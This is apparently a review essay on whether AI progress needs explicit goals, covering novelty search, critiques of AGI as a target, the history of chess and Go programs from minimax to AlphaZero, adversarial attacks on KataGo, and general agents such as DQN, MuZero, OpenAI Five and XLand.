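A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is designed to score the stepping stones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes its measure, which is based on clades, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose that agent A solves 40 percent of the problems and its descendants reach 42, while agent B solves 30 percent and its descendants reach 50. A search that scores each agent only on its own result would rank A higher, but one that scores whole clades would rank B higher. This approach both develops Lehman and Stanley's work and responds to it, because it deals with deception by improving the score rather than abandoning it.

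*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that removed the explicit objective. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text, in place of the human users. When the models made all the choices, they published dozens of minor variations on the same few shapes. With a memory of their last ten steps, they produced large numbers of nearly photographic soda cans. Their collections became more varied when Earle and colleagues replaced a quarter of their choices with random ones, or gave the models up to 1,000 different personalities.

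With 1,000 personalities, the models scored 0.734 on a measure of how many different things the images seemed to depict, slightly above the 0.730 for human users. But between 10 and 20 percent of the images in the collections with many personalities were unreadable patterns, which apparently raised the score. The human collection did better on most of the other comparisons, and Earle and colleagues judged it visually more diverse and refined. Removing the objective was therefore not enough to match the human collection. Picbreeder's users were also good at noticing which odd shapes were worth keeping, and nobody has managed to write down how they judged this.

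### Choosing what counts as new

Novelty search has a similar gap, because somebody has to decide which differences in behavior count. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position, which suits the maze well because the goal is also a position. If they had counted left turns instead, the program could have rewarded robots for spinning in new ways near the start.

They tested how much this choice matters and found that novelty search works even with a fairly crude measure. It still worked when they divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all positions within a square as the same, although it took about three times as long. It also worked when they recorded 200 positions along each robot's path. It did much worse when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, solving the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in very different parts of the maze then counted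 as the same, so the program had no basis for keeping some of the useful ones.

Too much open space is a more serious problem for novelty search. With two outer walls gone, a robot could always stop somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 such runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, so the result doesn't favor objectives, but it shows that novelty search relied on the walls to keep it near anything useful.

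A developer who tried to reach intelligence through novelty search would have to deal with far more worthless results. A program can print new strings of random letters forever, and almost none of them will be worth reading. The developer has to say which kinds of novelty matter, and that brings back much of the question that novelty search seemed to avoid. One answer is to use a language model to judge what people would find interesting, as a system called OMNI does. The developer then doesn't have to define "interesting", but the search still follows a standard that the model learned from human writing.

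Lehman and Stanley draw another answer from nature. Organisms can live in almost any way as long as they reproduce, so evolution may be partly a search for novelty with a minimum requirement. A developer could likewise keep anything new that passes a basic test. Lehman and Stanley's comparison depends partly on the view that undirected change, rather than natural selection, explains why some organisms became so complex, and they admit that biologists disagree about this.

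### The objections to AGI as a target

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object specifically to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they argue that it is not exact enough, whereas Lehman and Stanley distrust ambitious goals even when they are exact, as the skull was.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a shared name makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they don't. They also argue that vagueness leads to bad science, because undefined claims are hard to test. One of their examples is a paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". They list eight things that researchers have meant by generality, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts, and its success on data it hasn't seen. They want researchers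 to define specific, measurable properties before arguing that these are desirable. Chollet would agree with much of this, though Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that his benchmark does more good than harm.

They advise pursuing many specific goals through many approaches, and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing those goals. They too cite the neglect of neural networks, and add that the AI industry meanwhile invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Like Stone, they see variety as a protection against such mistakes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive for much the same reason. But a specific goal can still deceive a team into rejecting a stepping stone because it doesn't look like progress.

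Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also say that if the field does need one unifying goal, it could be to support and benefit human beings. Few people would object to that goal, though it is even less exact than AGI. It might help a research community decide what is worthwhile, but would hardly help an engineer choose between two designs.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and reject generality itself. They argue that people only seem general because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but ordinary computers play far better, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution shaped people to adapt to the kinds of tasks that mattered for survival.

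Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, and that people can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem supports their case less than they suggest, because it gives all possible problems equal weight, and in the world some problems arise more often than others. Their point about limited resources doesn't depend on the theorem, because a system that spends all its effort on a few tasks can usually do them better than one that divides the same effort among thousands.

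Goldfeder and colleagues still want research to have a target. They require a good goal to be achievable and internally consistent, with a clear way of measuring progress, which they value as highly as Chollet does. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable and Chollet's as inconsistent, because Chollet uses the word "general" for a human ability that he admits is limited. They instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

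This target is much closer to Chollet's than the criticism by Goldfeder and colleagues implies, since he also cares about how efficiently a system learns. It also works as an account of intelligence, because Goldfeder and colleagues use it to choose methods. They favor self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from data without human labels, and world models, which let a system plan by predicting the results of its actions. Silver and colleagues had started from a different definition and given priority to reward.

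The word "important" exposes the new definition to an objection that Goldfeder and colleagues raise against OpenAI's definition of AGI. They object that testing for "most economically valuable work" would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but people will keep finding new things important too. A tester could avoid trying every task by measuring how fast a system learns a sample of unfamiliar ones, but the result could depend heavily on which tasks the tester chose.

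## Chess and Go: what was pursued and what was gained

Chess and Go have exact rules for who wins, so it is fairly easy to compare what developers aimed at with what they got. Some of the earliest chess programmers, however, cared less about winning than about what a winning program might reveal about human thought.

### Chess as psychology's fruit fly

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1988), in *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, first published in 1958, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". People plan and weigh alternatives when they play chess, so it was reasonable to hope that a program would have to do the same. Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, used such programs to help interpret a human player's thinking. Simon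 and Chase (1973), in *Skill in Chess*, compared the game to Drosophila, the laboratory fruit fly. Geneticists had built up their knowledge around a few convenient species, and Simon and Chase thought that psychologists likewise needed standard tasks. All of these researchers wanted a theory of how thinking works, and winning at chess was a way to get one.

Newell (1972), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, worried that psychologists' results were not adding up to an explanation of human behavior. He listed 59 phenomena they had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. He admired the experiments but doubted that thirty more years of them would produce that explanation. One of his remedies was to choose a single complicated task, perhaps chess, and explain all of it, including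 perception, memory, planning and the different ways people learn. He accepted that chess leaves out many important mental activities, because "no task is universal".

Newell also told experimenters to find out which method a person is using, since people can do the same task in radically different ways. Machines can too, so if a program plays as well as a chess master by a method that no master uses, its success reveals little about masters.

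Chase and Simon theorized that chess masters recognize many familiar arrangements of pieces. Newell pointed out that this didn't yet explain why masters play better. The natural next step was to attach a move to each arrangement, and someone would then have to build a program that worked this way and see how it played.

### Searching a tree of moves

Most chess programmers instead developed Shannon's plan of looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula. The possible moves form a tree that branches each time a player has a choice. In this small tree, White has two moves, Black has two replies to each, and positive scores favor White.

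| White's move | Scores after Black's two replies | Score White can count on |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 or +3 | +1 |
| B | −2 or +6 | −2 |

The best position in the tree is worth +6, but White can't get it by choosing B, because Black would choose the reply that leads to −2. The program therefore plays A. This procedure, called minimax, can be used on a tree of any depth. It starts from the final positions and works back, taking the lowest score wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White does.

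A program can reach the same decision with less work by using alpha–beta pruning. Once it knows that A guarantees +1 and that one reply to B leads to −2, it can drop B without looking at the other reply. With 40 legal moves in every position, a full search two moves ahead for each side covers 40⁴, or 2.56 million, final positions. Alpha–beta pruning can get the same answer from about 3,200 of them if the program examines the best moves first.

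The search still has to stop somewhere. If it stops just after White's queen takes a pawn, the formula records a gain of 1, even if Black can take the queen on the next turn. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and they reduce it by searching further wherever the position has not settled (Ensmenger 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*).

Shannon expected programs that search everything to be slow and weak, and he preferred ones that concentrate on promising moves, as people do. But full search was easy to program, worked despite mistakes in the code, and improved as computers got faster. Microchess, a 1976 program, needed only 1,024 bytes of memory. According to Ensmenger, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach after Chess 4.0, which used minimax and alpha–beta pruning, won a computer chess championship in the early 1970s. He argues that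 their focus on tournaments produced much better chess programs but little basic theory, and drew effort away from methods that might have been useful elsewhere.

### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

McCarthy (1997) made the same complaint in *AI as Sport*, a few weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

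McCarthy named three things that human players do and programs would need to do for harder problems. People examine only the promising moves. Some also recognize that a move resembles one they have already rejected. An early Soviet program could do this, but the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide the board into parts, think about each part somewhat separately, and then consider how the parts interact. He thought people would play almost as well as usual on a board 8 squares by 32, but existing programs would have far too many moves to search deeply.

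McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas. Like Chollet later, he thought researchers had been pursuing the wrong score.

Levinson, Hsu and colleagues had already debated the problem at a conference, in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991). Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the panelists, said that most work on chess programs was engineering rather than science. Because faster programs won more games, researchers had more reason to spend time making code ten percent faster than to start a long project such as a program that learns. Tony Marsland saw more value in competition. He said twenty years of championships had shown which methods worked, and he thought other parts of AI would benefit from such direct comparisons.

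Schaeffer also expected conventional methods to fall short of the world champion for a long time. That prediction was proved wrong within six years, but his complaint that the programs explained little could still be right.

Levinson's own program, Morph, was closer to what Newell had asked for. It stored patterns of attack and defense, rated how promising each was on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusted the ratings after every game. Levinson did not tell it how much the pieces were worth, and it looked only one move ahead. He hoped to connect AI with research on human thinking, and after three months he reported "many encouraging signs". Morph was based on a theory of chess skill, but a programmer who wanted to win the next tournament had little reason to copy it.

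### Deep Blue

Deep Blue's builders aimed to beat the world champion, and in May 1997 they did, by 3½ points to 2½. Their machine still followed Shannon's basic plan from 1950, but it ran 480 purpose-built chess chips in parallel, and its formula covered about 8,000 features of a position, compared with the handful in Shannon's. It also searched forcing sequences more deeply than quiet ones and drew on a database of grandmaster games.

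By 1991, Hsu had lost some of his faith in expert advice. On that year's panel, he reported that several rounds of changes by strong players had done little to improve Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, and that some had made it worse. He proposed that people say only which features matter, such as an isolated pawn, and let statistics from recorded games largely determine how much each feature counts. This was a step toward the bitter lesson that Sutton described in 2019.

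Deep Blue could only play chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected a successful chess machine to reach the core of human thinking. Deep Blue showed that champion chess was possible without humanlike thought, which was a useful finding because nobody in 1958 could be sure of it. McCarthy was more critical because Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computation as a human player. He took this as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence.

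### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, so a search two moves ahead for each side would reach nearly 4 billion positions. A formula like Shannon's doesn't help much, because all the stones are alike and a stone's value depends on where it stands. McCarthy thought computers were weak at Go because it was "absolutely necessary" to divide the board into parts, and nobody knew how to make a program do that well.

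DeepMind's developers wanted to beat the best human players. In a 2016 paper in *Nature*, David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues described how their program, AlphaGo, did it. They gave the board to neural networks as if it were a small image, since similar networks had recently become very good at recognizing photographs. The training had several stages:

1. The developers trained a policy network, which estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each move, on about 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time, when earlier programs had managed about 44 percent.
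2. They had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to win more often. The new version beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.
3. They used the new version to generate millions more games, and trained a value network on them to predict the winner from a single position.

At first the value network memorized games instead of learning to judge positions. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the network could do well in training by recognizing the game. The developers solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game.

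When AlphaGo played, it used the networks to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which explores some branches much more deeply than others. Each pass starts at the current position and follows the moves with the highest value of

Q + P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is how well the move has done on earlier passes, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is how often the search has already tried it. The full formula also scales the second term. A move with a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.6 and nine earlier tries gets 0.50 + 0.6/(1 + 9) = 0.56. A move with a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.3 and one earlier try gets 0.45 + 0.3/(1 + 1) = 0.60, so the search tries it next, even though its results have been slightly worse.

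At the end of the branch, AlphaGo evaluated the new position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout, in which a fast but crude move-picker played the game to the end. It then updated Q for every move on the path. After thousands of passes, it played the move it had tried most often.

The developers tested how much each part contributed by building versions without it. The versions' ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

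| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| With a simple move predictor instead of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

This is good evidence for Guan's view that progress comes from combining different features. Pattern recognition without search lost more than 1,300 points, and search that was poor at selecting moves to consider lost about 800. But the developers found the right combination by playing games. Rather surprisingly, the search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the improved copy that beat it, perhaps because people consider a wider range of good moves. Developers following a theory that favored the strongest available player would have chosen the wrong component.

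AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, 4–1 in 2016. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Its developers did not give it a procedure for dividing the board, so either McCarthy was wrong that Go requires one, or the networks learned something that served the same purpose. The policy network connected patterns directly to moves, like the program Newell wanted someone to build. But DeepMind's developers were not trying to explain how human masters play, and a network that predicts a person's move may choose it by a different process than the person did.

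### Learning from self-play

AlphaGo had started from human games. In 2017 DeepMind's developers introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used none. They gave it the rules, the symmetries of the board, a tree search, and a single neural network that supplied both the move probabilities and the predicted winner. The network began with random weights and learned through self-play, meaning games against itself:

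1. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a tree search before each move.
2. It records each position, the share of the search that went to each move, and the eventual winner.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the network to bring its outputs closer to those records.
4. The program plays new games with the adjusted network.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the training objective was to minimize

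(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part of the training loss compares the network's prediction v with the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the error is 0.8² = 0.64. The second part compares p, the network's probability for each move, with π, that move's share of the search. It is smallest when the two match. Self-play improves the program because searching usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The network learns to guess that move without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

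After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had beaten top professionals online. The developers also trained a similar network to imitate human play, and each program did better at the goal it was trained for. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it after a day of training.

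AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but the program learned them only much later in its training.

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In their 2018 paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It won about 91 percent of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero at Go. It searched about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish searched about 60 million. The difference in computation was less than a thousandfold, because running a large network on one position takes much more work than applying a handwritten formula.

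Kasparov welcomed AlphaZero as a sign that chess could still be a laboratory for studying cognition, long after phone apps had overtaken Deep Blue. But although the method was general enough for three games, each AlphaZero network could play only the one it had trained on. The chess network needed about 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day 12,000 years. That much experience would greatly lower AlphaZero's score under Chollet's formula. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, went further by learning without a copy of the rules to use in its search.

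### Whether developers must add each feature

Guan claims that machines lack any features their developers did not add. The change from Deep Blue to AlphaGo fits this claim, because learned pattern recognition came with a new kind of component.

He has more difficulty explaining what AlphaZero's network then learned. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. For about 100,000 positions, they calculated the answers to questions such as whether a king is in check, how safe it is, and which side has more material. They tried to predict each answer from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. If the sum predicts the answer accurately on new positions, the concept is easy to read from those numbers. They repeated the test at different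 layers and different stages of training.

McGrath and colleagues found that many chess concepts became easy to detect in AlphaZero's network as it trained. They also estimated how much its predictions depended on each piece, and the values settled close to those in chess manuals. Unlike Shannon, AlphaZero's developers did not program in piece values, and training did not reward the network for having them.

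These concepts are untargeted abilities, so they count against Guan's claim if a chess concept is a feature in his sense. He could answer that it isn't, because developers added the general feature of pattern recognition and king safety is just one of the patterns. But this makes his claim much weaker, because developers then need to add only a capacity to learn, and learning can supply nearly everything else.

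McGrath's method is also limited, because the information it finds in a network may play no part in choosing a move. Erik Jenner and colleagues addressed this in a 2024 study of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero. They studied its network without the tree search, in positions where one sequence of moves was clearly best. From the network's internal numbers, they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. When they altered the numbers for the squares involved in those future moves, the network often chose worse moves. So the network had learned to do some looking ahead, which its developers had built only into the tree search. However, the developers had trained it to predict the results of searches, which strongly favored this ability.

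Stockfish shows how developers can choose a component without deciding whether it is a crucial aspect of intelligence. Volunteers improve the program by testing each proposed change in thousands of games against the existing version. Until 2020 it scored positions with a handwritten formula. That August, the volunteers added a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi in 2018. They had trained it largely on scores from Stockfish's own searches, which used the handwritten formula. The new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous release. The volunteers later removed the formula altogether.

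The Stockfish volunteers chose the network because it won more games. Guan argues that this kind of test can't identify relevant features, but here it did. The history still partly supports him. For years, chess programmers had mostly made small improvements to handwritten formulas, which is the kind of distraction he worries about, though he doesn't mention this case. The volunteers adopted a network only after AlphaZero and the shogi programmers had shown what one could do. An account of intelligence that favored learning might have led them to it sooner, but one that left out learning, as AI textbooks often did until the mid-1980s according to Chollet, would have delayed them. A network is also useful to Stockfish only if it doesn't slow the search too much. Nasu designed one that ran quickly on ordinary processors, an engineering advance that didn't require a theory of intelligence.

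### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 paper, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could easily beat it.

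The attack leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of its opponent's groups. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe and plays elsewhere, often until it is too late to prevent the capture. A person who knows the rules can see the danger by counting the empty points next to the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

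KataGo could defeat world champions, yet it misjudged whether a group would survive, which is one of the basic questions in Go. It had learned to judge the kinds of groups that appear in ordinary games, although its record against strong players had suggested that it understood captures in general. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so training did little to improve its judgment of them. The training objective was again an imperfect stand-in for the task goal, because KataGo's developers wanted a program that wins at Go but trained one that wins against opponents like itself.

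People have blind spots too, and a program that loses to one strange strategy has not lost everything it knew about Go. But a person who lost this way would probably understand the mistake after a game or two. Repairing KataGo proved much harder. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a 2024 paper, and trained new attackers against each one:

- KataGo's developers had already trained it on positions from the original attack. A new attacker won 91 percent of its games.
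- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for several rounds. A new attacker still won 81 percent.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An attacker won 78 percent.

The defenses often worked against attacks KataGo had seen, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings instead of the rule that makes all of them vulnerable.

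Supporters of an account of intelligence can reasonably say that the win rate did not reveal this failure, but their own remedy is less clear. A tester following Chollet's definition would sensibly try unfamiliar positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, however, found the weakness by optimizing a program for a narrow task, beating KataGo by any legal means. KataGo's creators had not noticed the weakness.

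### What further experiments could settle

Opponents of the necessity claim can fairly say that developers reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi by aiming to win, and that their programs learned some human concepts along the way. Defenders can reply that none of these programs was intelligent in the broad sense that Legg and Hutter or Chollet had in mind. Because each goal was to win a single game, the results can't show whether pursuing a broader goal would produce broader ability.

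McCarthy's board of 8 squares by 32 would be a good test of whether chess programs have learned principles that don't depend on the usual board. Developers could build a network that accepts boards of different sizes, train it only on the normal board, and compare its first games on the wide one with those of human players. If its strength held up about as well as theirs, that would suggest it had learned such principles. If it needed millions more games to adapt, its concepts would be narrower than McGrath's results suggest.

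Testing whether an account of intelligence speeds up the work would take a different experiment, in which two teams get the same computers, budget and new game. One team could try anything that wins, while the other would have to justify each component by a stated theory of intelligence. Morph and Deep Blue are the closest comparison in chess history, but it was hardly fair, because Levinson had a small university project that was trying to learn about human thinking, while Hsu had IBM's money and was trying to beat a champion.

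## From one game to many: whether generality must be a goal

Developers who set out to win at chess or Go built programs that could do little else. Other researchers set out to build agents that could handle many tasks, and some started from a definition of intelligence.

### Building a program from a definition

AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it needs unlimited computing power. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a rough version that could run on an ordinary workstation. Hutter helped develop it, as did David Silver, who later led the work on AlphaGo.

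AIXI learns by considering every computer program that would have produced its experience so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It then picks the action that would bring the most reward over a set number of steps, averaged over those programs' predictions. Suppose only two programs fit its experience. One is 10 bits long and predicts that pressing a button will bring a reward of 1, and the other is 12 bits long and predicts no reward. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit halves the weight, so the shorter program counts four times as much, and AIXI's expected reward from pressing the button is 0.8.

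Nobody can check every program or every possible future. Veness and colleagues therefore used a much smaller set of predictors, which predict what comes next from the most recent part of the agent's experience, and still favored simple ones. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo later did. They called the result MC-AIXI.

They tested it on nine small problems, including mazes, tic-tac-toe, three-card poker and a version of Pac-Man. In a problem called Tiger, one door hides a tiger and another hides gold. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85 percent of the time. After one listen, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. If a second listen agrees with the first, the chance of being right rises to 97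 percent and opening the door is worth about 6.7 points. A good player therefore listens again. MC-AIXI was not given the odds or the effects of its actions, so it had to learn this from its rewards.

MC-AIXI came close to the best possible play on eight of the problems and did at least as well as two other learning programs. In Pac-Man, the largest problem, it learned to look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

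A definition of intelligence had led to a working program that could learn several unrelated games. But for each problem, its developers still chose how much recent experience the program used and how far it looked ahead. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound. The theory describes ideal behavior for an agent with unlimited resources, so it was little help in deciding which simplifications to make.

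### Atari games as a test of general ability

Joel Veness, the lead developer of MC-AIXI, also worked on a more practical test, described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). The software lets a program play hundreds of games made for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score.

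Bellemare and colleagues mention Hutter's and Legg's theories in their introduction as attempts to formalize general ability. Later, they judge that formal measures of this kind need much more work before they are as practical as a large collection of existing games. They kept general ability as the goal but replaced the formula with three requirements. The tasks had to be varied, interesting enough to represent problems an agent might face in practice, and designed by independent people so that researchers could not favor their own methods.

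"The Arcade Learning Environment" also proposed that developers tune a method on a few games and then test it on others. It used five games for tuning and 50 more, chosen at random, for testing. This is a milder version of Chollet's later demand for tasks that developers have not seen. DISCO, a method that looks for objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the rest. Developers who had tested it only on the first five games would have missed this weakness.

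In early tests, learning programs beat simple strategies, such as always pressing the same button, in only 40 of the 55 games. In Tennis, the best strategy was to do nothing, because a player who does not play never loses a point.

The definition also had some influence at DeepMind, which Legg co-founded in 2010. Legg, Silver, Veness and Marc Bellemare all co-wrote DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* paper on Atari games. The paper calls a wide range of competencies a central goal of general AI and cites Legg and Hutter's definition there. DeepMind did not use their formula to train or score the program. The definition seems to have influenced the choice of problem much more than the design of the solution.

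### One method, many networks

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) first described DeepMind's Atari program, DQN (short for deep Q-network). The aim was to connect reinforcement learning to a neural network that works directly on images. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, DQN learned which joystick actions to take from the raw pixels, so nobody had to write rules for recognizing a ball or a spaceship.

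For each possible action, the network predicts Q, the future score that will follow, with later points counting slightly less. After each move, the learning algorithm compares the prediction with

reward + γ × (highest predicted Q in the next situation)

where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later points. Suppose the network predicted 5 for moving left. The move earned 1 point, the best action in the next situation has a Q of 5, and γ is 0.99. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the prediction for moving left. DQN also stores its past experience and learns from random samples of it, so it does not learn only from whatever just happened.

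By 2015, DeepMind had trained DQN on 49 games with the same algorithm, network design and settings. It reached at least 75 percent of a professional human tester's score on 29 of them. Using the same setup for every game made sense only because the developers wanted a general method, since someone who cared only about Breakout would have adjusted the setup to suit that game.

But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights and using about 38 days' worth of play. A network trained on Breakout had learned nothing about Pong, even though both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes between a reusable training procedure and a single set of weights that works across games, and treats success on an unseen game as a further test.

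How general DQN looks depends on what counts as the agent. Legg and Hutter's agents can learn while they interact with an environment, so the agent could be the whole learning algorithm, which would be credited with all the games it learns, while a trained network with fixed weights would be credited with little more than one.

Researchers who shared the Atari benchmark measured generality in different ways. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that evaluation methods had become very diverse and raised concerns about them. Chollet complained that researchers had long tested reinforcement learning agents on the same tasks the agents had trained on. According to *Learning to Play*, a program succeeded on 57 Atari games in 2020 with the help of a component that adapts the learning to each game.

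MuZero made the method broader in a different way. AlphaZero's search needed the exact rules to work out the position after each move, so nobody could use it where the rules were unknown. MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, learns a substitute for the rules:

1. A network turns the board or screen into a set of numbers that summarizes the situation.
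2. For each action the search considers, the network predicts the next summary and the immediate reward.
3. From each summary, it also predicts which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

The search then plans with these predictions. The summaries don't need enough detail to redraw the screen, because training rewards only predictions that are useful for planning. For example, MuZero could ignore a moving background cloud that never affected the score.

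MuZero set a new standard on Atari games and remained superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. Its developers had broadened the method by no longer supplying the rules of each game, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson better than Guan's advice to add features of intelligence. But like DQN, MuZero had to be trained separately for each game.

### A huge effort on one game

OpenAI spent far more computation on a single game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five was trained over ten months, mostly by having the newest version play itself. Chollet puts its experience at 45,000 years of play.

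The developers wanted to beat professionals, so they simplified the game. OpenAI Five could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the developers left out items that let a player control several characters at once. Handwritten rules set the order in which heroes bought items. Winning was too rare an event to learn from efficiently, so the developers used their knowledge of Dota to add rewards for things like collecting resources.

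In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. The developers then let the public play against it for four days, partly to see whether unusual tactics could defeat it consistently. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, counting 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Excluding those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent.

Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games in total. Chollet concludes that it was brittle, because non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably within days. The totals confirm that such players could beat it and that some teams did so more than once. But they don't show how often a successful team could repeat its win, which matters because even champions sometimes lose to weaker opponents.

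OpenAI Five's design makes its narrowness easier to establish. Its input was a list of about 16,000 values describing a Dota match and its outputs were Dota actions, so it could not have played another game however long it trained. Its failure to become general is therefore little evidence of what a more flexible network would have learned from the same amount of computation.

The training method was more general than the player it produced. OpenAI had used the same training platform for a robot hand, and Berner and colleagues expected their approach to work for other contests between two teams if developers could run enough simulations at once. As with DQN, developers could reuse the procedure but had to train again for each new task.

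### XLand and AdA

In its next projects, DeepMind tried to build a single agent that could handle tasks it had never practiced. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, created XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. It builds each goal from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives the goal along with its view of the world, and earns reward for every moment the goal is met.

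Stooke and colleagues also had to decide how to measure general ability. An agent that scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on every task, but at the 25th percentile of their scores, the first agent has 0 and the second has 0.5. The researchers adjusted the scores to make tasks comparable and tried to improve results at every percentile, so that a few excellent scores could not make up for many failures.

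Training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not work well enough, so the researchers had the program keep changing the tasks to suit the agent's current ability, and used each generation of agents to help train the next. One agent could play Capture the Flag at the first attempt, although it was not among the 700,000 games the agent had trained on. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve.

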